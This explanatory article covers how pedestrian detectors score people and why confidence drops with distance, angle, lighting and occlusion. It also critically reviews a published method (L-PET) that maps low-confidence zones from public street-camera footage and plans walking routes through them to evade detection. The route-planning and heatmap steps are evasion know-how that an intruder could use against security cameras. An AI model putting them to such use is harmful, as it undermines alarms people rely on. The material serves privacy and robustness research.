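# Attacks on pedestrian detectors in blind spots, and defences that raise detector confidence

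## What is a blind spot of a pedestrian detector?

A pedestrian detector is a program that takes a camera image and marks the people in it with boxes. Cities use detectors on street cameras to count passers-by, security firms use them to raise alarms, and carmakers build them into systems that brake for people in the road. The detector gives each box a confidence score from 0 to 1 and discards every box that scores below a detection threshold, which the operator sets. A person who is close to the camera and facing it usually scores high, but the same person may score much lower when further away, side-on or badly lit. A blind spot is an area within the camera's view where the detector gives people low scores or misses them.

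Shams, Nassi and colleagues used the term in roughly this sense in *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025). They studied footage from Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, Broadway in New York and Castro Street in San Francisco, and asked whether a pedestrian without special clothing or equipment could cross undetected by keeping to areas where the detector is weak. They cite a figure of nearly 22,000 street cameras in Tokyo, or 1.67 for every 1,000 residents.

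### From camera frame to final boxes

Suppose a street camera records a frame of a man standing side-on at the far kerb. The usual detector, as described in *A convnet for non-maximum suppression* (Hosang, Benenson and Schiele, 2015), would process the frame in three steps: propose a set of windows, score each window, and remove the windows that overlap. The user then sees only the remaining windows whose scores pass a threshold.

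Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first generate proposals, and a second stage then decides which of them contain an object, as *FeatureNMS* (2020) explains. Single-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD have no separate proposal stage. Both kinds produce several candidate boxes for the man at the kerb, for example one around his whole body, one that cuts off his feet and one that includes part of a lamp post.

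The detector then scores each candidate. According to *Adaptive Confidence Threshold for ByteTrack in Multi-Object Tracking* (2023), scores in the YOLO family reflect both the probability that the class appears in the box and how well the box fits the object. So a box can score low because there is little sign of a person in it, or because it fits badly around a person who is plainly there. Suppose the man's three boxes score 0.42, 0.37 and 0.31. The score of 0.42 can't be read as a 42 per cent chance that the box holds a person unless a separate check of scores against outcomes supports that reading.

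When a detector draws three boxes around one man, the standard way to remove the extra two is non-maximum suppression. The program keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the next-highest remaining box. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. In a worked example on faces in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), 60 boxes pass the score threshold and suppression reduces them to two, each within a couple of pixels of a true face centre. Applying the threshold after suppression would give the same result, because the program deletes a box only when it overlaps a higher-scoring one.

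Duplicate removal can also delete the boxes of real people. Take two people walking abreast, each in a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, with one box 30 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 14,000 pixels and together cover 26,000, which gives an IoU of 0.54. With a limit of 0.5, the program treats the second person as a duplicate of the first. Raising the limit keeps that person's box but also lets through more real duplicates, a dilemma that *NMS by Representative Region* (2020) describes for crowded scenes. *DeconfuseTrack* (2024) reports that in dense crowds suppression discards the boxes of heavily occluded people even when those boxes have high scores. Lowering the detection threshold will not recover these boxes, because their scores are already high.

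The man at the kerb stands alone, so his box, with a score of 0.42, survives. The program then discards the box if the threshold is 0.5 and keeps it if the threshold is 0.4. For the same image, detector and box, the threshold determines whether he appears in the output.

A very low threshold would miss fewer people but let through more false detections. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) note in *ByteTrack* that most trackers, which follow each person from frame to frame, keep only boxes that score above a threshold such as 0.5. In their example, a person walks behind someone else and the score of the person's box falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1, so a tracker with that threshold loses the person at the second frame. Keeping every box would keep this person, but it would also keep a box in the same frame that contains only background. Their method therefore keeps a low-scoring box only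 if it lies where an existing track predicts that a person should be. O'Shea-Wheller (2026) explains in *ByteTraX*, a modified version of that tracker, that low scores do tend to go with false detections, but the scores of true and false detections often overlap substantially, so a threshold alone cannot reliably separate them.

### Counting hits and false alarms

At a given threshold, the detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people in the test that it finds. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of empty areas in the test where it reports a person.

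An invented example shows how they change together. The boxes around five people score 0.95, 0.88, 0.71, 0.42 and 0.15, and the highest-scoring boxes in five empty areas score 0.45, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02.

| Threshold | People found | TPR | Empty areas with a box | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |

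With each step down the table, the detector finds one more person but also raises more false alarms. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the use. Comparing two detectors at one threshold can mislead if one of them just gives higher scores to everything.

The AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem by covering all thresholds at once. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen person scores higher than a randomly chosen empty area. The count above has 25 pairs of one person and one empty area, and the person scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

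The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Taking the square root of all ten scores raises the man's from 0.42 to 0.65, above a threshold of 0.5, but it also raises the empty areas at 0.45 and 0.30 to 0.67 and 0.55. TPR at 0.5 goes from 0.6 to 0.8, FPR goes from 0 to 0.4, and the AUC stays at 0.88. Setting the threshold to 0.25 on the original scores would give exactly the same boxes. Raising scores therefore improves detection only if it changes their order, so that people score higher than background that previously outscored them.

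Real footage also has to be labelled to show which areas contain a person and which are empty. Shams and colleagues used a detector, SSD, to do this. They ran it on one frame every two seconds, took one of its person boxes as the positive sample, and took a random rectangle in which it had detected no people as the negative one. A detector under test scored a hit if any of its boxes intersected the person box, and a false alarm if any intersected the rectangle. This rule is laxer than the common benchmark practice, which requires an IoU of at least 0.5 with a human-drawn box. A bigger problem is that people whom SSD missed can never appear among the positives. They may even be standing in a supposedly empty rectangle, where a better detector would get a false alarm for finding them. The people SSD misses are probably concentrated in blind spots, so the resulting TPR is least informative there.

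### Three situations under one name

"Blind spot" can refer to three situations, and what a detector can do differs between them.

A detector may give a fully visible person a low score because of where they stand. The man at the far kerb, for example, is at a distance and angle where the detector performs poorly. In tests by Shams and colleagues, changing only the angle at which a person stood moved one detector's mean score between 0.55 and 1.0 in the most extreme case. Lowering the threshold recovers the person if the detector still produces a low-scoring box. If it produces no box, a lower threshold won't help, but a better-trained detector might, because the information is in the image.

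Occlusion, where an object or another person hides part of someone, is a different problem. The visible part may be only a shoulder and half a head. A detector can still improve here by learning to recognise people from parts. It can also fail when removing duplicate detections, as the crowd results show. The Shibuya recordings have large areas of low confidence far from the camera, where people are small, and another area close to it, where a pole partly hides people as they pass. A map of mean scores shows both as weak areas but does not show whether the cause is distance or occlusion.

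A person may also be wholly out of the camera's sight, behind a parked van or outside the frame. This is closest to what drivers mean by a blind spot. The image contains no pixels of the person, so retraining the detector or changing its threshold can't help. A second camera or another sensor with a different line of sight could detect them. A tracker that tracked the person earlier can estimate where they have gone. The one built by Zhang and colleagues keeps a lost track for 30 frames (one second at 30 frames per second) in case the person reappears. It doesn't output a box during that time, which seems right, since it has only a prediction of where the person is.

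### Evading a detector on purpose

Poor lighting and lamp posts cause misses by accident, whereas an evasion attack deliberately makes a detector miss something it would otherwise find. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines evasion somewhat more narrowly, as modifying an input to a deployed model so that the model's prediction changes while the input stays similar to the original. In poisoning, by contrast, the attacker tampers with the model or its data during training. A person who picks a route through weak areas modifies the input only by choosing where to appear in it, so this fits NIST's definition loosely, but the intended result is the same.

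Attacks may be digital or physical. In a digital attack, someone alters the pixels of the image after the camera has recorded it, which requires access to the file or the video stream. A physical attack changes something in the world that the camera then records. The usual tool is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern optimised to make a detector fail, worn on a shirt or a hat. Other physical attacks aim a projector, a laser or infrared light at the scene or the sensor. Physical attacks are harder than digital ones because the same print has to work at different angles, at different distances and in different light, none of which the attacker controls.

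Attackers also differ in what they know. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or none, and may only be able to submit images and read the results. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, for instance knowing the architecture but not the learned parameters. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but NIST says they are worth studying because they test a system against the worst case. White-box attacks also include adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence in place. These are a much harder test of a defence than attacks designed without that knowledge.

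The pedestrian whom Shams and colleagues imagine is best described as a grey-box attacker. This person knows which detector the camera system uses, has recorded footage of the scene, for example from a public live stream, and can run the detector on that footage at home. They don't need access to the operator's system or an optimised pattern.

### Street cameras and vehicle cameras

That preparation works because the camera does not move. Each pixel shows the same patch of pavement or wall day after day, so an attacker can collect and average the detector's confidence scores for people who pass there. A four-hour recording, sampled every two seconds, gives about 7,200 frames. Defenders can use the fixed view as well. The system in *Vision-based Pedestrian Alert Safety System (PASS) for Signalized Intersections* (2019) stores a mask of the junction that marks the roadway and the crosswalk,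 and ignores detected pedestrians whose positions fall outside it. However, Shams and colleagues state that their maps hold only for the same location, lighting conditions and detector architecture.

When a camera is on a moving vehicle, a pixel no longer corresponds to a fixed place, so one that shows a shop window now may show a crossing two seconds later. Distance and angle still affect the detector, but nobody can build a stable map of weak places in the image by watching one scene for hours. Tracking results give some idea of how much the motion matters. On a large driving dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that matching people and vehicles by predicted position worked much worse than matching them by appearance, which they attributed to camera motion and the long gaps between labelled frames. Shams and colleagues leave vehicles to future work, so their findings on routes and rescaled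 scores apply only to fixed street cameras.

The people who evade detectors also differ. Someone who evades a street camera may be protecting their privacy, and Shams and colleagues mention operators who stream footage of passers-by without consent or store it on unsecured servers. An intruder could use the same method, with the same footage and route, to reach a building without setting off an alarm. If the method works, the operator's system fails to count the person or raise an alarm, and anyone who relied on the alarm may be worse off.

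When a vehicle's detector misses a person, that person has usually made no attempt to hide, and the car may hit them. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) notes that detectors for driving typically also estimate an object's distance, orientation and speed. If the detector discards the bounding box of a person in front of the vehicle, the vehicle can therefore be left without any of these estimates for that person. A very low confidence threshold is also dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for an empty stretch of road puts its passengers and the traffic behind it at risk.

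## How much does confidence fall with position, light and occlusion?

Shams and colleagues filmed a person standing side-on, 5 metres from a camera mounted 1.8 metres above the ground. Faster R-CNN's average score was 1.0 in the afternoon and 0.55 at night, so a system with a threshold of 0.6 could have missed the person after dark. Other positions and other detectors produced equally large falls. The falls don't follow a simple rule such as "further away is worse", and part of the fall may come from how the team averaged the scores.

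### One person at 72 positions

The person stood still for one minute at each of 72 positions, which combined three distances (2.5, 5 and 10 metres), eight body angles and three camera heights (0.6, 1.8 and 2.4 metres). The team recorded every position in direct sun at about 11:00, in the afternoon at about 16:00, at night at about 20:00, and indoors in a lab, for a total of 288 videos. They ran five detectors with designs dating from 2015 to 2022 (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, SSD, DiffusionDet and RTMDet) on each video. For each video and detector, they averaged the scores of all the boxes labelled "person".

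Here are the averages for four of them with the person side-on at 5 metres and the camera at 1.8 metres:

| Detector | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.99 or more | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| SSD | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| DiffusionDet | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

In daylight, Faster R-CNN's average confidence stayed between 0.99 and 1.0 at every position. At night the averages ranged from 0.55 to 1.0, and in the lab from 0.57 to 1.0. Most of the loss at night came from side-on positions, where the averages had a mean of 0.77 across all distances and heights, compared with 0.99 when the person faced towards the camera or directly away from it.

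Position affected the confidence of YOLOv3, SSD and RTMDet in every kind of light, though not to the same degree. RTMDet's confidence varied little at some positions. With the camera at 0.6 metres and the person 5 metres away, its average confidence ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 in the afternoon and from 0.72 to 0.83 at night, depending on body angle.

YOLOv3 had the worst results. Its average confidence was 0.0 for at least six side-on positions, three of them in the lab and only 2.5 metres from the camera. In the morning sun, with the camera at 1.8 metres and the person 10 metres away, both profiles scored 0.0, while the same person facing the camera scored 0.63. The lowest averages above zero are around 0.26, so the software probably discarded all boxes below about 0.25. If so, 0.0 means that YOLOv3 produced no usable box in the whole minute.

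Mean confidence fell with distance for YOLOv3 in the morning but rose for Faster R-CNN at night. Averaged over all heights and angles, YOLOv3 scored 0.90 at 2.5 metres, 0.85 at 5 metres and 0.48 at 10 metres, while Faster R-CNN scored 0.84, 0.89 and 0.98 at the same distances. The largest distance effect that Shams and colleagues report for Faster R-CNN, from 0.56 to 1.0, matches the scores for a side-on person at 5 and 10 metres. At close range, a high camera points down steeply and may cut off part of the body, which could explain some of the lower scores there, but the team did not test this.

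Darkness didn't always lower the scores either. At 10 metres, with the camera at 1.8 metres, YOLOv3's confidence averaged 0.84 at night and 0.32 in the morning sun.

These irregularities are a reason to be careful with individual numbers. A person who stands still for a minute gives hundreds of nearly identical frames, so each average is closer to one observation than to hundreds. At night, at 10 metres and with the camera at 1.8 metres, Faster R-CNN's average confidence was 0.57 for one profile of the person and 1.0 for the other, although the two outlines are roughly mirror images and should score about the same. DiffusionDet's averages for the same two positions were 0.45 and 0.96, and SSD's were 0.43 and 0.87. If all three ran on the same videos, as seems likely, the cause is probably something in one video, such as a shadow or the background, rather than the body angle.

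The average also covers every "person" box, not just the box around the person, so false detections can lower it. If a detector gives the person a score of 1.0 and a shadow on the wall a score of 0.1 in every frame, the average is 0.55, even though the detector found the person every time with full confidence. Extra boxes could explain some isolated drops, such as the one at night with the camera at 2.4 metres and the person 5 metres away, where Faster R-CNN averaged 0.56 for one profile and 1.0 at the other seven angles. Shams and colleagues do not report how many boxes each frame contained, so it's unclear how much of the fall comes from extra boxes.

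The test is therefore good evidence that a detector's output can change a lot when a person turns or the light fades. It doesn't provide a curve of confidence against distance that applies to other streets.

### Building a confidence heatmap

To see whether the effect exists in ordinary street scenes, Shams and colleagues turned to public footage from fixed cameras: six recordings of Shibuya Crossing, six of Broadway and five of Castro Street, each about four hours long. They made a confidence heatmap for each recording and detector, as follows:

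1. Take one frame every two seconds and run the detector on it.
2. Set up two grids the size of the image, with a zero at every pixel. One grid will hold the sum of scores and the other the number of boxes.
3. For each "person" box, add its score to the first grid at every pixel inside the box, and add 1 to the second grid at the same pixels.
4. After the last frame, divide the sum by the number of boxes at every pixel that at least one box covered.

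If three boxes covered a pixel during the four hours, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the heatmap value there is 0.6. The 17 recordings supply about 122,000 frames.

A heatmap of this kind maps the ground only roughly, because a person's score is assigned to every pixel in the box around them, including those showing the shop window behind their head. Someone close to the camera has a tall box, so their score also spreads over pixels that show the road further back. A person who waits 90 seconds at a red light appears in about 45 sampled frames, while someone who hurries past may appear in two, so a few people who linger can dominate the value of a quiet spot.

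Average scores varied with location in all three places and with all five detectors. The experiment with one person can't explain the low-scoring areas far from the camera at Shibuya Crossing. It stopped at 10 metres, where Faster R-CNN still scored close to 1.0 in most positions, and street cameras film people much further away.

### People the heatmap leaves out

The heatmap averages over boxes, not people. A person the detector misses has no box, so they don't affect the average.

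In an invented example, 100 people walk through each of two spots. The detector finds 40 of them at the first spot, with an average score of 0.8, and all 100 at the second, with an average score of 0.6. Because the heatmap averages only the scores of detected people, the first spot looks stronger even though the detector misses 60 people there. Counting each missed person as zero would reverse the order, with 0.32 for the first spot and 0.6 for the second.

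The minimum score that the software keeps also affects the heatmap. If the operator lowers it, the detector might draw boxes, each with a score of 0.2, around 30 of the 60 people it used to miss at the first spot. It would then find 70 people instead of 40, but the heatmap value would fall from 0.8 to 0.54. Comparing two detectors by their heatmaps can therefore favour the one that misses more people.

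In the grid of box counts, a pixel with few boxes may mark a place where few people walk or one where the detector misses most of them. Only an independent count, for example by a human observer, can distinguish the two. Where no box ever appeared, the heatmap has no average, so a wall and a perfect blind spot look the same. Shams and colleagues leave such pixels out when they search for routes.

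A low value on the heatmap is thus fair evidence that people there get weak scores when the detector finds them, but a high value is not evidence that it finds most people. L-BAT has the same limitation because it uses these averages to rescale scores. So does the test with one person, where a frame without a box didn't lower the average unless no frame in that minute had one.

### When something hides part of the body

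The pole at Shibuya Crossing partly hides passers-by, so it matters how much of a person must be visible for a detector to find them. The most direct measurements come from still images, not a fixed street camera. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) tested seven detectors on 724 images of 820 people, with between 0 and 99 per cent of the body hidden. Some of the obstacles were really there and others were pasted in. The paper gives results for each ten-percentage-point band of occlusion, with at least 55 people per band.

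The share of people detected generally began to drop markedly once more than half of the body was hidden. RetinaNet's results worsened earlier, from about 30 per cent occlusion. SSD and its smaller variant SSDlite still found a very high share of people at 60 per cent occlusion, but they produced roughly 100 times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN. In one image of a partly hidden person, Faster R-CNN produced four boxes and the correct one scored 88 per cent, while SSD produced 84 boxes and the correct one scored 22 per cent. A threshold low enough to keep SSD's correct box could also let in dozens of false ones.

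The comparison between detectors has a weakness at the highest levels of occlusion. Mask R-CNN did best on people who were more than 80 per cent hidden, but the team had also used Mask R-CNN to mark the visible area of each person. They checked complex cases at very high occlusion by hand, but the labels may still favour Mask R-CNN over the other detectors.

Gilroy and colleagues built their own image set because the usual benchmarks define heavy occlusion differently. CityPersons, a set of street images taken from a vehicle, uses the label for people who are 35 to 75 per cent hidden, while EuroCity Persons uses it only above 80 per cent. Someone who is 60 per cent hidden is therefore heavily occluded in CityPersons but only moderately occluded in EuroCity Persons, so a miss rate for "heavily occluded pedestrians" means little without the name of the benchmark.

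Measurements of occlusion can also be wrong. For CityPersons, annotators draw a line from the head to the point between the feet, guessing where the feet are if they can't see them. Software turns the line into a full-body box whose width is always 0.41 times its height, and compares it with a box around the visible part. This works for a person behind a parked car, where the visible box stops at the waist. It should work badly for a person behind a narrow pole, like the one at Shibuya, because parts of the body stick out on both sides. The visible box is then about as large as the full one, even if the pole covers a third of the person.

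*An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (2022) adds that benchmarks usually overlook self-occlusion, where one part of the body hides another. When a pedestrian is side-on, for example, the trunk often covers the far arm. The paper's method, which Gilroy and colleagues used for their images, partly avoids both problems. It locates body parts such as elbows and knees, checks which are visible, and adds up the visible surface using a rule that doctors developed to estimate how much of the body a burn covers.

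Distance may also account for some of the apparent effect of occlusion. In the KITTI images, which come from a camera on a car, *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports that a detector missed 27 per cent of largely occluded pedestrians and 3 per cent of visible ones. The occluded pedestrians were also further away, at 16.9 metres on average compared with 13.2, although a difference of less than 4 metres seems unlikely to explain a miss rate nine times as high. In Gilroy and colleagues' KITTI results, all seven detectors did worse on the more occluded groups but, as they note, those groups also differ in size and lighting.

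### Do newer detectors still miss these people?

Shams and colleagues tested five detectors, none of them recent. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images that vehicles recorded in 31 European cities. The eight included two versions of YOLOv12, a 2025 model. The study used the usual benchmark rule of an IoU of at least 0.5. The table gives the share of people missed at four thresholds.

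| Detector | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-S (small) | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |
| YOLOv12-X (large) | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |

With no confidence threshold, YOLOv12-S drew a matching box around 94 per cent of the people in the test. A threshold of 0.5 discarded the matching boxes for about a quarter of all the people. The street-camera results are similar, with many people present in the raw output but scored below the threshold. Khoshkdahan and colleagues report only misses, though, so the number of false alarms with no threshold is unknown.

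Cascade R-CNN did far better here than YOLOv12, even though it is an older design. It was trained specifically on pedestrians, while YOLOv12 was trained on a general set of everyday objects.

The same study breaks the misses down by body part. At a threshold of 0.25, averaged over the eight detectors, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a joint in the lower body was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. With YOLOv12-S at a threshold of 0.5, the miss rate was 39.1 points higher when the left ankle was hidden. That difference can't be attributed to the ankle alone, because someone whose ankle is hidden is often standing behind a car that also covers the knees and hips.

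Detectors again did worse on side-on pedestrians, but by much less than in the experiment with one person. On average, they missed side-on pedestrians 3.0 points more often than people facing the camera and 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. For YOLOv12-X at a threshold of 0.5, there was no gap between side-on and front-facing people. Posture mattered more. At the same threshold, YOLOv12-S missed people with their legs together 13.8 points more often than people in mid-stride. The volunteer in the experiment by Shams and colleagues was standing still, so some of the low side-on scores there may reflect a difficult combination of stance and angle that is less common among people who are walking.

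All these people were more than 60 pixels tall, so they don't include the distant figures in the weak areas at Shibuya. Khoshkdahan and colleagues checked whether size could explain the differences by repeating the analysis with people taller than 110 pixels. Every gap stayed in the same direction, and the average gaps for posture and body angle changed by less than 1.5 points.

*DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison with even newer models. It reports recall, another name for TPR, on CityPersons and on CrowdHuman, a set of crowded images that average 23 people each.

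| Detector | Recall, CityPersons | Recall, CrowdHuman |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.428 | 0.602 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.514 | 0.680 |
| YOLOv12n | 0.516 | 0.674 |
| YOLOv13n | 0.509 | 0.671 |
| YOLO26n | 0.496 | 0.671 |

The three recent models clearly beat SSD but are no better than Faster R-CNN, which dates from 2015. They do need less computation. YOLO26n uses about 5 billion operations per image, compared with about 251 billion for Faster R-CNN. The "n" versions are the smallest of their families, and larger ones may do better: YOLOv11s found 0.541 of the people in CityPersons, compared with 0.513 for the smaller YOLOv11n. The figures also cover everyone in the images, not only people who are partly hidden. Still, they suggest that a city shouldn't expect to miss fewer pedestrians after replacing an old detector like Faster R-CNN with a small modern one.

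Neither of these studies repeats the lighting test or uses a fixed street camera, so it is unclear whether current models' confidence still drops from near 1.0 to near 0.5 at night.

### The centre and the edge of the picture

Heatmaps suggest that detectors are weaker in some parts of an image because of position alone, and accuracy does vary across the image. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Zone Evaluation*, divided images into five nested zones, from an outer ring covering 36 per cent of the area to a central rectangle covering 4 per cent. They tested 13 versions of common detectors on COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 kinds of object, of which people are only one. They measured average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of boxes that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

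All 13 detectors did better in the centre than in the outer ring. The gap ranged from 10.7 points for YOLOv5-m (46.7 against 36.0) to 15.9 for DETR (45.7 against 29.8).

Because photographers tend to put large objects in the middle, Zheng and colleagues compared only objects of similar size. Detectors still did better on objects near the centre of a photograph than on those near the edge, by more than 10 points. To test position directly, they cut 14,976 objects out of photographs, scaled them to one size and placed them in a three-by-three grid on a black background. Detectors did no better on objects in the central square than on the rest, and one detector did worst there. Objects that came from the centre of a photograph were easier to detect than those from the edge, wherever they were placed in the grid.

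The drop in confidence therefore comes from how objects look near the edge of a photograph, not from their pixel coordinates. Zheng and colleagues describe the differences between these objects and those in the middle as imperceptible to people. Some of the difference may arise because the frame cuts off more objects at the edge, and a cut-out of a partly visible object is missing the same parts.

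This affects how to read a heatmap from a street camera. The average at a spot reflects how large people usually appear there, which way they walk and what stands in front of them. Someone who looks different from the usual passer-by may get a very different score. If a stretch of pavement has low values because everyone crosses the view side-on, a person who turns towards the camera there could well score high. The pole is different because it hides part of anyone who walks behind it, whichever way they face.

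### Why the scores fall

The simplest cause of lower confidence is a lack of pixels. A person's height in the image is inversely proportional to their distance, so someone who is 340 pixels tall at 5 metres is 170 pixels tall at 10 metres and 34 at 50 metres. Many detectors then shrink the image, and reducing a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 leaves the person at 50 metres about 11 pixels tall. The small YOLO model that Wang and colleagues build on divides a 640-pixel image into grids of 80 to 20 cells per side, so each cell is 8 to 32 pixels wide. The distant person is less than two cells tall on the finest grid and a third of a cell tall on the coarsest, which leaves very little detail to distinguish them from a bollard.

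Occlusion can also lead a detector to give a badly placed box a high score. Wang and colleagues describe a person with only their head visible. The detector's classifier may give "person" a high score, because a head is a strong clue, but the part that places the box has no good way to locate the feet. Duplicate removal can then keep this box and delete a better one. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score when the edges of the box are uncertain. On CityPersons, this change alone raised average precision (at an IoU of 0.5) from 59.6 to 61.3, a small gain that supports their explanation.

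Detectors probably do worse on people seen side-on because a narrow outline, with the arms down and the legs together, has fewer features that mark it as a person. The rarity of the pose is a popular explanation, but it can't be the main reason unless the training images had very different proportions from the data that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used. In that data, 31.3 per cent of people were side-on and 30.1 per cent had their backs to the camera, yet the detectors found people from behind most reliably. The detectors also missed people with straight elbows more often than those with bent elbows, even though straight elbows were three times as common.

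Scarce training examples do matter in other cases. When Zheng and colleagues removed positive training samples near the edge of the image, the gap between centre and edge grew, and when they removed samples from the centre, the gap could reverse. *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* (2023) also found that adding samples for the weaker half of the image, left or right, narrowed the gap between the halves. But extra examples don't help with everything at once. After YOLOv12-S had trained further on CityPersons, the effect of a hidden left ankle at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 39.1 to 27.7 points, but the overall miss rate at that threshold rose from 31.3 to 33.6 per cent. The gap between side-on and front-facing people also grew, from about 1 point to about 5.

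## Can a person avoid detection by choosing where to walk?

A confidence heatmap shows where a detector usually gives people low scores, so a pedestrian could use one to plan a route through a street scene. Shams and colleagues wrote a program to plan such routes, the Location-based Privacy Enhancing Technique (L-PET). On their heatmaps, the highest score along an L-PET route is on average 0.06 to 0.09 lower than along a direct one. They don't report anyone walking such a route, and the reduction would probably be smaller for a real walker.

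### What the walker has to know

The walker needs footage of the scene and must know which detector the operator uses. Shams and colleagues say that research on attacks usually assumes the attacker has both. Unlike an attacker with a laser or projector, the walker carries nothing that might alarm bystanders.

Finding out which detector is in use may be harder than getting the footage. A public live stream shows the street but not the software that analyses it, and the operator may have retrained a standard detector on its own images. A walker who guesses wrong could cross at a spot where the real detector works well. Someone who plans to cross at night also needs footage recorded at night.

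L-PET doesn't use the operator's detection threshold, so a walker can find the route where the detector is least confident but can't tell whether that confidence is low enough to avoid detection.

### Finding the route with the lowest peak

L-PET treats the heatmap as a network. Each pixel that at least one person box covered becomes a node, with links to its neighbours, including the diagonal ones. The heatmap value at the pixel is the node's score. The search works like this:

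1. Begin at the start pixel. For every pixel, store the highest score on the best route to it found so far.
2. Among the pixels not yet processed, pick the one with the lowest stored value.
3. For each of its neighbours, take either this stored value or the neighbour's own score, whichever is larger. If the result is lower than the neighbour's stored value, replace that value and note which pixel the route came from.
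4. Repeat until no pixels remain, then follow the notes back from the end point to the start. If the trail breaks off, L-PET returns no route.

L-PET uses a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. It scores each route by the largest weight along it, rather than by the sum of the weights as in the ordinary version.

Suppose the scores at three points are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 on route A, and 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3 on route B. L-PET chooses A because its highest score is lower (0.6 against 0.9), although B has the lower mean (0.5 against 0.6). If a walker's scores match the map and the threshold is 0.7, A is the right choice because the detector misses the walker all along A but finds them once on B. If the threshold is 0.5, the detector finds them at all three points on A and still only once on B. Choosing the route with the lowest peak therefore makes most sense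 when that peak is below the threshold.

Shams and colleagues want routes where both the maximum and the mean detector confidence are low, but their search minimises only the maximum, so any fall in the mean is incidental. Once a route has had to cross a pixel at 0.7, the search treats a continuation through pixels at 0.3 and one through pixels at 0.65 as equally good.

### How much lower the scores are

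For each recording and detector, the team picked ten random start points and ten random end points and paired each start with each end, giving 100 pairs. For each pair, they compared L-PET's route with a direct route and a random route of random length. The table gives averages over the 17 recordings.

| Detector | Highest score: L-PET | Direct | Random | Mean score: L-PET | Direct | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
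| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DiffusionDet | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| SSD | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| RTMDet | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The paper's abstract gives reductions of up to 0.09 in the maximum and 0.13 in the mean. The 0.13 is the difference from random routes with Faster R-CNN. People seldom take a random route across a street, so the direct route is the fairer comparison. The mean is 0.07 lower than on the direct route.

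The benefit also depends on the place. Compared with direct routes, L-PET lowered Faster R-CNN's average maximum score from 0.90 to 0.75 on Castro Street, but only from 0.76 to 0.68 on Broadway and from 0.75 to 0.72 at Shibuya Crossing. The random end points may explain some of the small differences, because a route that has to finish at a pixel with a score of 0.85 cannot have a maximum below 0.85. A walker who can choose where to enter and leave the scene might do better than these averages.

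How much these reductions help a walker depends on the detection threshold, assumed here to be 0.5. For Faster R-CNN, the average maximum confidence on L-PET's routes was at least 0.59 in every recording, so a typical route still crosses a place where people usually score above the threshold. For RTMDet, the average maximum is below 0.5 even on direct routes, so the walker has little need for L-PET. The route matters most when the threshold lies between the average maxima with and without L-PET, as with DiffusionDet (0.48 with, 0.56 without) and SSD (0.43 with, 0.52 without). Shams and colleagues don't report the share of routes that stay below any given threshold, which would have been more informative than the average maximum.

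Even on a route whose peak is just below the detection threshold, a person can still be detected, because each heatmap value is an average. If four people crossed a pixel with scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.67, the map shows 0.48, but two of them scored above a threshold of 0.5. Lowering someone's score doesn't hide them if it stays above the threshold. *VFACamou* (2026), a study of patterned clothing seen from drones, similarly warns that lowering the "person" score may leave an accurately placed box that still reveals where someone is.

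### Testing a route on the map that produced it

The team scored each route on the same heatmap that L-PET had used to choose it. L-PET searches for the route with the lowest maximum on that map, so on this measure it was certain to match or beat any other route between the same two points through pixels that boxes covered. The only finding is the size of the difference, which is probably too large.

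This is because some pixels have low averages by chance. Suppose only two boxes covered one pixel, with scores of 0.30 and 0.34, while 500 boxes covered another and averaged 0.50. L-PET favours the first pixel, although two boxes are weak evidence that the next person there will score 0.32. A search through hundreds of thousands of pixels will tend to pick ones whose averages are low by chance. Direct routes ignore the scores, so they don't have this bias.

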